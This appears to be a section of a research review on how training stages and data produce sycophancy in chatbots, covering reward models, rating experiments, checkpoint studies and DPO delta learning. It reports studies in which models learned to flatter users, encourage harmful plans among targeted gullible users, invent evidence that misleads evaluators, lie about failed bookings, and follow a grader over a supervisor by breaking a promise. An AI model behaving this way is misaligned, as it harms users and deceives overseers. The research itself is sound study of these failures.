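Sharma and colleagues also tested Claude 2's reward model by using it for best-of-*N* selection. An earlier Claude model wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best from increasingly large sets of them. As the sets grew, the selected responses agreed less often with wrong answers the user had suggested and were less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who had written a famous poem. By the theory's standard, the rewards on those prompts favoured correction.

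During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model's comments on a piece of writing depended more and more on whether the user claimed to like it. The model also repeated more of the misattributions, whereas best-of-*N* selection with the same reward model had reduced them. The two methods started from different models, optimised the reward to different degrees and used different prompts. Under the theory, any of these differences could reverse the direction of change. Sharma and colleagues do not settle on an explanation.

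Some of the sycophancy was there before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed to it. Training with this reward model did not remove the sycophancy, although training with one that strongly penalised it should have.

One comparison suggests that the reward model already had some ability to tell true responses from false ones, but gave it too little weight without a reminder. The team began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. The reward model then selected less sycophantic responses from the same set. The added exchange contained no facts about poems or health fads, so the improvement must have drawn on existing ability.

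In the last of these tests, the team told a model to be sycophantic about the misconceptions and had the reward model pick the best of 4,096 responses. This made the responses more truthful overall, but on the hardest misconceptions the chosen response still failed to refute the error about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred truthful responses would have reduced this to about 25%, so a truthful response was usually available and the reward model usually did not choose it.

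### Reward gaps in public reward models

Claude 2's reward model was a single system from 2023 that Anthropic had not released. Shapira and colleagues, whose theorems predict when agreement will rise, measured the reward gap in three public reward models with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They took the prompts from the question sets that Sharma and colleagues had published. In some, the user suggests an answer, for example that muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising. In others, the user objects to an answer the assistant has already given and asks "Are you sure?"

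For each prompt, a language model was instructed to write 64 responses that supported the user's stance and 64 that put accuracy first. Without these instructions, the model might have produced too few responses of one kind for a reliable average. Each reward model then scored all 128 responses.

The gap was positive, meaning that agreement scored higher on average than correction, on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. A positive gap was slightly more common when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested one, and about as common in the largest reward model as in the smallest. On the other 60 to 70% of prompts, the reward models scored corrections higher on average, so moderate optimisation should make a chatbot more accurate on those prompts.

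A minority of prompts can still determine the overall result, because training changes behaviour most where the model's answers vary. Suppose the gap is +0.5 on 35% of prompts, where the model agrees with the user 30% of the time. On the other 65% the gap is −0.5, but the model has high confidence in the facts and agrees only 5% of the time. At pressure 1, overall agreement rises from 13.8% to 16.5%. If the model had started at 30% agreement on every prompt, the same rewards would have lowered overall agreement to 27.9%. The share of prompts with a positive gap is therefore not enough to predict how training will change a particular model.

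Shapira and colleagues then checked whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap, had a different model write several responses to each, and used the reward model to choose the best. As the number of responses grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, since the same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the responses. Still, it was not guaranteed. The gap measured on responses written to instructions also held for responses that another model wrote without those instructions. The average score was also a good enough guide to the direction of change, though a few very high-scoring responses could have reversed it. The team also found more sycophancy in the second model after reinforcement learning than before it, but the reward used in that training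 may not have resembled the three they measured.

The figure of 30 to 40% may overstate the bias against truth. An instruction to support the user tends to produce warmer and more confident prose, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been scoring this style. They did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also contain no false belief. In one template the user's hesitant suggestion is correct, and in one of the paper's example prompts the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. If such prompts counted towards the total, some of the positive gaps were harmless. On the other hand, reward models are most likely to identify the correct answer on questions from trivia and reasoning benchmarks, so the share could be higher for beliefs about marriages or neighbours.

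### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

For those beliefs, the best evidence comes from experiments on people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first compared how often 11 models and human advisers endorse what a person has done or plans to do. The models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is a relative increase, so if people endorsed 39% of actions, the models would endorse about 58%.

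In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, human advisers answering general requests for advice endorsed the user's action in 39.1% of the replies that took a clear position. The models' rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged about 87%, which is more than twice the human rate and 48 percentage points above it. On forum posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51% of the time, compared with a human baseline of zero. The *Science* article doesn't show how the 49% figure was calculated, but these two gaps average about that, so it almost certainly means percentage points.

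These rates exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed the action nor objected to it, and most replies to the advice questions did neither. Across all replies, the models explicitly endorsed the action about 25% of the time and people about 12%. The gap shrinks to 13 points, but the models still endorse about twice as often as people.

Frequent endorsement doesn't show that users like it, so Cheng and colleagues tested this in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. The community had found the poster at fault in all four, while GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the community. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed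 that a person or an AI had written it.

In the third experiment, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table gives the estimated effect of validation compared with disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

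| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the response | Intention to return | Belief that one was in the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varied tone | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 |
| Imagined dispute, varied source | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 |

In relative terms, participants rated the quality of validating replies 9 to 15% higher. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the adviser 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A friendly tone made little difference. Participants rated a reply lower when they believed it came from an AI, but validation raised ratings about equally either way.

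These are moderate effects, and the comparison was between two extremes. The disapproving chatbot in the third experiment had instructions to be polite and empathic but to treat the user as being in the wrong. No participant received a neutral or balanced verdict. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore show that people prefer approval to disapproval, even when the disapproval is polite, but not whether they prefer approval to a balanced reply, such as one that finds some fault on each side.

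The third experiment is also harder to interpret because, according to the preprint, the researchers deliberately chose conflicts in which either side could reasonably be defended. An adviser that called every participant's conduct unacceptable must sometimes have been unfair, so it may have deserved a low rating. The first two experiments are better evidence that people prefer mistaken approval, at least for readers who accept the forum's verdicts.

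The ratings also differ from preference data, whose labels usually come from people who see two responses side by side. Each participant here saw only one kind of reply. Seeing a good objection next to a flattering reply might make the flattery more obvious. The direction of the ratings fits the theory, but we can't calculate a reward gap from them.

### Paid raters, users and later judgment

Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers mostly preferred answers that corrected a stranger, while Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred an adviser who took their side. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that bias is worst when people rate answers to their own prompts. But the two studies differ in almost every other way. The first dealt with facts and used well-explained corrections, and the second compared moral approval with moral disapproval.

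If a personal stake made people favour validation, the effect on ratings should have been largest in the *Science* paper's third experiment, where the conflicts were real, but it was smallest there. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because the live conversations differed from the written replies in other ways. Imagining oneself as the user may be enough to produce the bias. That would also fit Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that the lean towards validation was strongest in a dataset for which paid workers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In that case, hiring independent raters would help little if they were told to put themselves in the user's place.

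Some research suggests instead that users think less of a chatbot that agrees too readily. Shapira and colleagues cite four studies from 2024 to 2026 to support the claim that systems seem less trustworthy when they rarely challenge a mistaken premise. One of them, *Flattering to Deceive*, an experiment with 100 participants, treats it as uncertain whether the public prefers agreeable answers in everyday use. The five-level study of validation also found that too much validation could make a chatbot seem biased. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise the field for mostly measuring sycophancy without asking how people perceive it, so there is little evidence to compare with these results.

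The two sets of findings may both be right if users object to sycophancy only when they notice it. Someone can see that a chatbot's agreement is worthless when it agrees that 18 − 12 is 5, but they have no such check when it says they were right to leave a sister off the guest list. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, 7% of the people who talked to the validating chatbot described it, unprompted, as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to the disapproving one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants gave no sign of finding the validating chatbot less impartial, even though it was instructed to take their side. The second experiment found that validation swayed people more when they thought the adviser was objective.

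This matters for training because raters usually judge replies immediately. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the chatbot right after reading its reply or talking to it, before they could act on what it said. Those who had received validation were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 10% in the live chats and by 21 to 28% in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read validation. If a refusal to apologise prolonged a quarrel, the harm would come after the rating and fall partly on someone who never rated the chatbot, so it could not affect the score.

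It is harder to say whether people would change their minds later. Cheng and colleagues suggest in the preprint that preferences may shift once users can see the sycophancy, much as people stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. They told participants about the manipulation at the end of each live session, after collecting the ratings, so the ratings could not reflect that knowledge. Intention to return has the same limitation, since it records what people expect to do just after a pleasant conversation. A second rating, taken after participants had heard the other person's account of the quarrel, would show how much they still preferred validation once they were better informed.

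## Experiments that change the training goal and measure the result

Ratings and reward gaps show which responses training would favour, but not how much a model changes when trained on them. To measure this, researchers choose the training signal themselves and compare the model before and after training. They need a baseline, and for several years they disagreed about how sycophantic a model is before it is trained on approval.

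### The dispute over base models

Studies disagree about whether base models, which have only been pretrained, are sycophantic. In Anthropic's 2022 study, Perez and colleagues showed models a short biography in which a user gave their views on politics, philosophy or AI research, then asked which of two positions the model supported. Large models usually chose the user's position, even when they were base models, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023 another researcher repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy, although some of the company's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. The same year, Wei, Huang and colleagues found in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* that agreement grew with both model size and instruction tuning in PaLM, a family of Google models with up to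 540 billion parameters.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because developers have since released open models with saved versions, or checkpoints, from each stage of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trace part of the old dispute to the usual measure, which counts how often a user's suggestion changes the model's answer. That count mixes the influence of the suggestion with how firmly the model held its answer. To separate the two, they define

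lead = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

and call the amount by which a suggestion reduces the lead its push. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

For example, if a base model gives its own answer a probability of 50% and the suggested answer 20%, its own answer has a lead of 0.92, so a push of 1 changes its answer. If further training raises the first probability to 97% and lowers the second to 1%, the lead is 4.57, and even a push of 3 does not change the answer. The further-trained model looks more robust, even though the suggestion moved it three times as far. Yao and colleagues found that training after pretraining made the typical lead two to twenty times as large.

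They also found two behaviours with different origins. Deference to a claim in the prompt was already present in every base model, and a professor's claim influenced the models more than a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong. When they compared each base model with its released descendant, the ranking of such claims agreed in 196 of 200 comparisons. Much of this effect may not be deference, though, because mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

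Models mostly began giving in during conversations after pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their correct answers. The released models dropped more than half of the answers they had given with low confidence and between 6% and 52% of those they had given with the highest confidence. Earlier researchers therefore reached opposite conclusions partly because they measured different things. The experiment recorded only the letter a model chose on multiple-choice questions, so the results may not predict what the same models would do in a longer reply.

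Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to follow three small open models through their training. The tests measure how often a model abandons a correct answer under pushback, how often it shares the user's opinion, and how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table shows the sycophancy scores in per cent.

| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
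|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback on facts | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

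Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. For advice, nearly all of the increase had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Olmo 3's opinion score rose most, by 11.7 points, in its final stage of reinforcement learning, where another model judges some of the answers.

Base models gave up correct answers most often in Yang and colleagues' pushback test, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' results. But the two tests apply different kinds of pressure. In Yang and colleagues' test, the user's objections escalate to include arguments and citations, while in Yao and colleagues' test the user objects without giving a reason. A base model that treats claims in its prompt as evidence could easily yield to the first kind of objection and not the second. The choice of test matters for preference training too. Olmo 3's pushback score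 rose by only 3.3 points at that stage, while the rise Blank and colleagues measured with other wordings was about six times as large.

These studies make it hard to argue that sycophancy comes only from training on preferences. Such training may still be partly responsible, because preference-trained chatbots wrote much of the models' fine-tuning data, and the models may have picked up sycophancy from them. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which follows 741 checkpoints across 30 lineages, also cites evidence that an earlier Olmo model began to follow suggested answers within a few billion tokens of pretraining, long before any fine-tuning.

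Each training stage changes the data, the objective and the amount of training together, so comparing stages also can't show which of these changes caused a jump in sycophancy, however large. To find the cause, researchers have to change the training signal on purpose.

### Training on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to earn a thumbs-up, with other language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. In each round, the simulated users talked to the chatbot and rated its replies, and the team trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They used a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs.

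In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to a drug, and rated it highly if it supported them. The original model almost never supported them, but within a few rounds of training it began to, and it became more extreme as training continued. In another setting, users asked about politics, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view their question implied. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from user ratings.

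Unsurprisingly, a model learns to validate people if all of them reward it for that. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which most users rewarded sound advice and a minority rewarded encouragement. The minority were described in ways that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a follow-up test, it still learned to target them when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

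The theory of reward gaps explains why such a small group can matter. Suppose the gap is +1 for the 2% of users who reward validation and −1 for the rest. The average gap is −0.96, so a model that couldn't tell users apart would learn to correct everyone. But if the model can identify the 2%, the gap in their conversations is still +1, which favours validating them. A company that looked only at average ratings would have little reason to suspect a problem.

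The mixed population is also a good control. In a single training run, the same model learned to validate only the users who rewarded validation. The ratings, rather than some general damage from fine-tuning, very likely caused this difference in how it treated users.

The experiment can't show how common such users are, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They concede that one of their other settings is unrealistic. In it, users who take harmful advice go on to have a good experience and rate the chatbot more highly. The simulated company also had no other training signal to balance the ratings, as a real company normally would. The results show that training on user ratings can produce targeted validation, but not how much it produces in a commercial chatbot.

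Standard tests would probably miss this kind of behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues on the models they had trained, and often found no change from the original models. They found no difference when only 2% of the therapy users had rewarded harmful answers.

### Training for warmth

A developer can also make a model more validating without using anyone's ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models to imitate the rewritten replies. The models ranged from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o.

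The warm models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm models' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. When the user stated a false belief, for instance that London is the capital of France, the gap grew to 11 points. It reached 12.1 points when the user expressed both a false belief and an emotion. Sadness had a particularly large effect, widening the gap to 11.9 points even without a false belief.

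Warmth added about 7 points of error when the user stated no belief, so only roughly 4 of the 11 points are sycophancy in the strict sense of extra agreement with the user. The other 7 are a more general loss of accuracy.

The natural objection is that fine-tuning simply made the models less capable. Ibrahim and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The exception was the smallest Llama model, whose score on the knowledge test fell by 8.6 points.
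- They refused harmful requests about as often as before, so the training had not broken their safeguards.
- They wrote shorter replies, and shorter replies contained more errors. After the team adjusted for length, warmth still added 7.0 points.
- Three of the models went through the same process with replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates changed by anything from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13.

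The cold models are the most useful control because they show that fine-tuning on rewritten conversations doesn't in itself make a model less accurate. But the team's recipe for warmth included validating language, along with empathy, informality and words like "we", so some of the agreement may come from training the models to validate people, which is narrower than training them to be friendly. The instruction to preserve facts reduces this problem, but the team compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals.

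Telling a model to be warm, without further training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. This suggests the models already associated warmth with going along with people. Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible reasons. People often soften the truth to be kind, and models may learn this from human conversations during pretraining. Raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier preference training. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two kinds of training because all five models had gone through both before it began.

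### Training on what evaluators find convincing

Approval and accuracy can also diverge when the person giving approval has no belief to protect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of such arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. Then 35 people, with the passage in front of them, each had three minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

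After the model was trained on the Chatbot Arena rewards, evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% after. With the other reward model, the share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model had learned to select or invent favourable evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions.

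Wen and colleagues found much the same with programming. They rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, to imitate how the student evaluators checked code. The students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points with little gain in correctness, and the share of faulty programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

The time limits probably make the effect look larger than it would be for a careful reader. Even before RLHF, the people judging the passage questions were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But ordinary users are often in a hurry too, and many couldn't check an answer no matter how much time they had.

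This result shows that training on approval can reward errors even if nobody enjoys being agreed with. It isn't sycophancy, because the evaluators hadn't said what they believed. Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers seem to have made the same kind of mistake when they sometimes preferred a persuasive falsehood to a correction. If a model has learned both to agree with users and to argue well for wrong answers, a user with a false belief could find it very hard to tell that the model's supporting arguments are wrong.

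### When the model learns what the grader wants

Reinforcement learning might also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for this strategy in four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). The checkpoints came from a training run that aimed only to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

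A model that follows its grader behaves just like one that follows its users if both want the same thing. To pull them apart, the team fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards a compact way of building lists in Python and users who prefer an explicit loop. In the other version, the two preferences changed places. If *R* is the share of programs that use the compact form, the measure is

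gap = log-odds of *R* when the grader prefers the compact form − log-odds of *R* when users prefer it.

If a model used the compact form 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, the gap would be 1.79. A positive gap means the grader's supposed preference had more influence than the users'.

The gap, averaged over 14 coding tests and three matters of style, grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. It also grew when the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or European law. It changed much less when they set users against the leadership, or when they set users or the leadership against European law. This makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints were simply more responsive to everything they had read.

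In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The conflict in this test was between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, so the result isn't evidence that the model put the grader ahead of users.

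The comparison with users covers only matters such as loops and quotation marks, and the team did not test whether the checkpoints would validate a false belief. The method may also be biased towards the grader. When the team trained another model to please users, the measure still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests, which they attribute mainly to that model's incomplete training. The growth of the gap is therefore better evidence than its size at any one checkpoint.

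A model that follows its grader should validate users when it predicts that the grader will reward validation, and correct them when it predicts that the grader will check facts. A developer who sees such a model correct false beliefs in a test can't be sure that it will do the same when it predicts that no one will check. Højmark and colleagues also point out that in ordinary chat a model could rely on habits of pleasing users, and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training.

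### Training that reduces sycophancy, and its costs

Training can also make models less likely to agree with users. Wei and colleagues used public language-processing tasks to make examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer. Papadatos and Freedman report that fine-tuning on such data reduced agreement with users' opinions about language research by 20% on average, but the improvement didn't carry over to politics or philosophy. The models seem to have learned to resist agreeing on one kind of question without learning to judge when a user's opinion matters.

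A model that learns to ignore opinions might also ignore users who are right. Yao and colleagues' results show how easily researchers could miss this, because a larger lead protects wrong answers from correction as well as right answers from bad suggestions. Suppose training cuts the share of objections that a model accepts from 40% to 20%, whether or not the objections are sound. The model will be more accurate only if its users are wrong in more than half of their objections. A test that includes only mistaken users would show an improvement and miss the sound objections that the model now rejects.

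Papadatos and Freedman's probe-based penalty made feedback on poems depend less on the user's opinion. They set the penalty to vary about three-quarters as much as the original reward, so the original reward remained the stronger influence. They didn't measure whether the chosen comments were less helpful to a poet, and left the trade-off between control and performance to later work.

Williams and colleagues tried to fix their own training, but the remedies sometimes backfired. They mixed in standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to stop the chatbot therapist from encouraging harmful plans, but it improved the model's benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. But in a setting where the chatbot had been lying about failed travel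 bookings, it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

Ordinary preference training can reduce one form of sycophancy while increasing another. In Yang and colleagues' results for Tülu 3, this training lowered the score for sycophancy under pushback from 50.9% to 45.1% but raised agreement with users' opinions from 84.8% to 92.0%.

### Does accuracy have to suffer?

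In these experiments, validation increased most clearly when models were trained on ratings from people who reward it or trained to imitate a warm style. Training on ordinary preference data had mixed effects. Training on evaluators' approval produced convincing errors, but the experiments did not test whether it also made the model agree with users more. In all these cases, the training signal either gave accuracy too little weight or depended on evaluators who had too little time to judge it.

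That makes the trade-off seem to come from the training signal, and some of the results support this. Williams and colleagues' chatbot kept giving sound advice to users who rewarded it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of approval, correctness rose, so their models had been capable of improving. But approval rose only slightly or fell. A company that makes its chatbot more accurate may have to accept lower ratings wherever people prefer the validating answer, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did when they asked about their own quarrels.

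A model can give way to users who are right without giving way to everyone. Yao and colleagues had users reply to a model's correct answer by naming a wrong one. Most of the released models switched almost as readily when they were confident in their answer as when they were unsure. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5, an ordinary chatbot, switched on nearly all of its least confident answers and only about a quarter of its most confident ones. Its training differs from the other models' in too many ways to identify the cause.

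Warmth is the harder case. All five of Ibrahim and colleagues' models lost accuracy when they were trained to be warmer, and none of the training examples were designed to teach warm disagreement. The team suggests rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on replies from people practised at being both kind and honest, such as skilled therapists. They leave open whether either approach would preserve both qualities.

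## Attempts to trace the behaviour to particular training data

Comparing checkpoints can show which training stage made a model more sycophantic, but not which examples were responsible. For most chatbots, outsiders can't search for those examples because companies keep the training data secret. Olmo 3's training data is public, so Blank and colleagues could search for the cause in the data from the stage after which the model gave in more often.

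### A rise at the DPO stage

In the team's two-turn test, the user objects to a correct answer without giving evidence. The team used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly. Only about 7% of the questions they tried qualified, and most of those were fairly easy, so a wrong second answer is unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge.

Olmo 3's rate rose from 12% to 32% at the DPO stage and was still 33% after the final stage, which trained on checkable answers. These rates are averages over the eleven objections. The rate depended heavily on an objection's wording, and after DPO it was 0% for one objection and 92% for another.

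After DPO, the model gave in more often only when the user objected without suggesting another answer. When the user named a specific wrong option, the model gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. The model was therefore already sycophantic before DPO.

### How DPO learns a difference between two models

Olmo 3's DPO dataset has about 260,000 pairs. The Olmo team made nearly half of them with a shortcut called delta learning, taking the chosen response from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. When Blank and colleagues trained on each kind of pair separately, the delta-learning pairs raised sycophancy to 38% and the GPT-judged pairs to 21%.

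*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) showed that preference training can improve a model even when both responses are weak, because the model learns from the difference between them. Suppose a model C writes every chosen response and a model R writes every rejected one. The reward that best explains the labels is then

*r*(*y*) = ln(*p*_C(*y*) / *p*_R(*y*)),

where *p*_C(*y*) and *p*_R(*y*) are the probabilities that the two models would write response *y*. A response that both models are equally likely to write has a reward of zero, however good it is. A response that C is much more likely to write has a high reward, whether it is a correct proof or a needless apology.

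Qwen3-32B gave in to 13.6% of challenges and Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6%, so the larger model gave in about 22 times as often. If the reward learned from ordinary prompts carried over to conversations where a user objects, giving in would score about 3.1 and standing firm about −0.1. The reward would then strongly favour giving in, even though Qwen3-32B stands firm 86% of the time. This would also explain how a student model can become more sycophantic than either of its teachers.

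DPO can pick up other unintended differences in the same way. Ettinger and colleagues found that delta-learning pairs also favour long answers, because larger models write more.

Blank and colleagues tested this explanation by training 15 new versions of Olmo 3 on responses from different pairs of teachers, drawn from nine models in three families. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The table shows some of the results as percentages. Before DPO, the student's rate was 12.5%.

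| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Chosen teacher's rate | Rejected teacher's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 13.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 13.6 | 5.3 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |
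| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |

Swapping the labels on the original pairs had the largest effect. The student gave in to 38% of challenges with the original labels (35% in the paper's main text) and 0.6% with the labels swapped. Both runs used the same responses, so the difference must come from which model's responses the training favoured.

Reversing the labels is not a practical remedy, because it trains the student to resemble a much weaker model. The student's accuracy on the full set of exam questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because it often gave no readable answer. When the user named a wrong option, the student still gave in 82% of the time.

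Some other results fit the explanation less well. Qwen3-14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet favouring its responses doubled the student's rate of sycophancy, while favouring the smaller model's responses halved it. Perhaps students learn to give in from some other difference between stronger and weaker models. The OLMo 2 teachers help separate these possibilities because the smaller one is more sycophantic. The student gave in more often when the labels favoured that smaller model, which suggests that sycophancy itself can pass to the student. But 15 runs that share nine teachers can't show how much of the effect comes from sycophancy rather than other differences.

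The effect also appeared when Blank and colleagues replaced DPO with six other methods that learn from both good and bad responses. The resulting models gave in to 32% to 45% of challenges. The highest figure is unreliable because that model gave no readable answer in almost half of its second turns, but another method reached 44% with almost no unreadable answers. When the team trained Olmo 3 only to imitate the chosen responses, its rate rose to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Most of the effect therefore depends on the contrast with the rejected responses.

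DPO does not always increase sycophancy either, and its effect can depend on which models wrote the training responses. The official DPO stage of Tülu 3 used responses that a GPT judge had selected from a varied pool of models, and it lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues repeated the stage with the same prompts but with responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27%.

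The labels in delta-learning pairs depend only on which model wrote each response. Training on these pairs can therefore make a model more likely to validate a user's mistake even if no rater favoured validation, although human preferences may have shaped the teacher models.

### Searching the pairs for sycophancy

If the DPO data included conversations in which the assistant wrongly gave in, a developer could delete them. Blank and colleagues found that only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn. A keyword search of these 10,000 pairs found 257 in which the user might be correcting the assistant, and an automated grader judged that only 11 of those involved facts. None of the 11 showed sycophantic agreement. The user typically asked for facts the assistant had missed, and both responses included them.

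Shapira and colleagues' theory doesn't require such conversations, only labels that favour agreement in mixed pairs. Blank and colleagues therefore had a language model record, for all 259,786 pairs, whether the user took a stance, whether that stance was true, and how strongly each response endorsed it. They didn't tell the model which response had been chosen.

When only one of the two responses endorsed a false stance, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for true stances and 49.6% for stances the judge considered unverifiable. The labels therefore strongly favoured correcting false beliefs and showed almost no preference where the truth was unclear.

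In the theory's terms, 10.6% corresponds to log-odds of about −2.1, so we would expect this stage to make the model correct false beliefs more often. It may have done so, since the judge looked at how responses treat a belief in the user's message, while the two-turn test measures whether the model abandons an answer it has already given. Blank and colleagues did not test both behaviours in the trained model. Their audit is strong evidence that labels rewarding agreement with false claims did not cause the increase, but it doesn't refute the theory for datasets whose labels do reward such agreement.

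### How data attribution works

A training example can cause a behaviour without resembling it. Data attribution tries to estimate which examples are responsible for a behaviour. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes this as making a counterfactual prediction that a model trained without those examples would no longer show the behaviour. Testing every possible subset would require far too many training runs, so researchers instead score each example, remove the highest-scoring ones and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour goes away.

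There are several ways to calculate the scores. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one is to look for training text that the model has reproduced almost word for word. Another is to use gradients, which describe how each example changes the model's parameters. This method can detect influence even when the output doesn't repeat any of the example.

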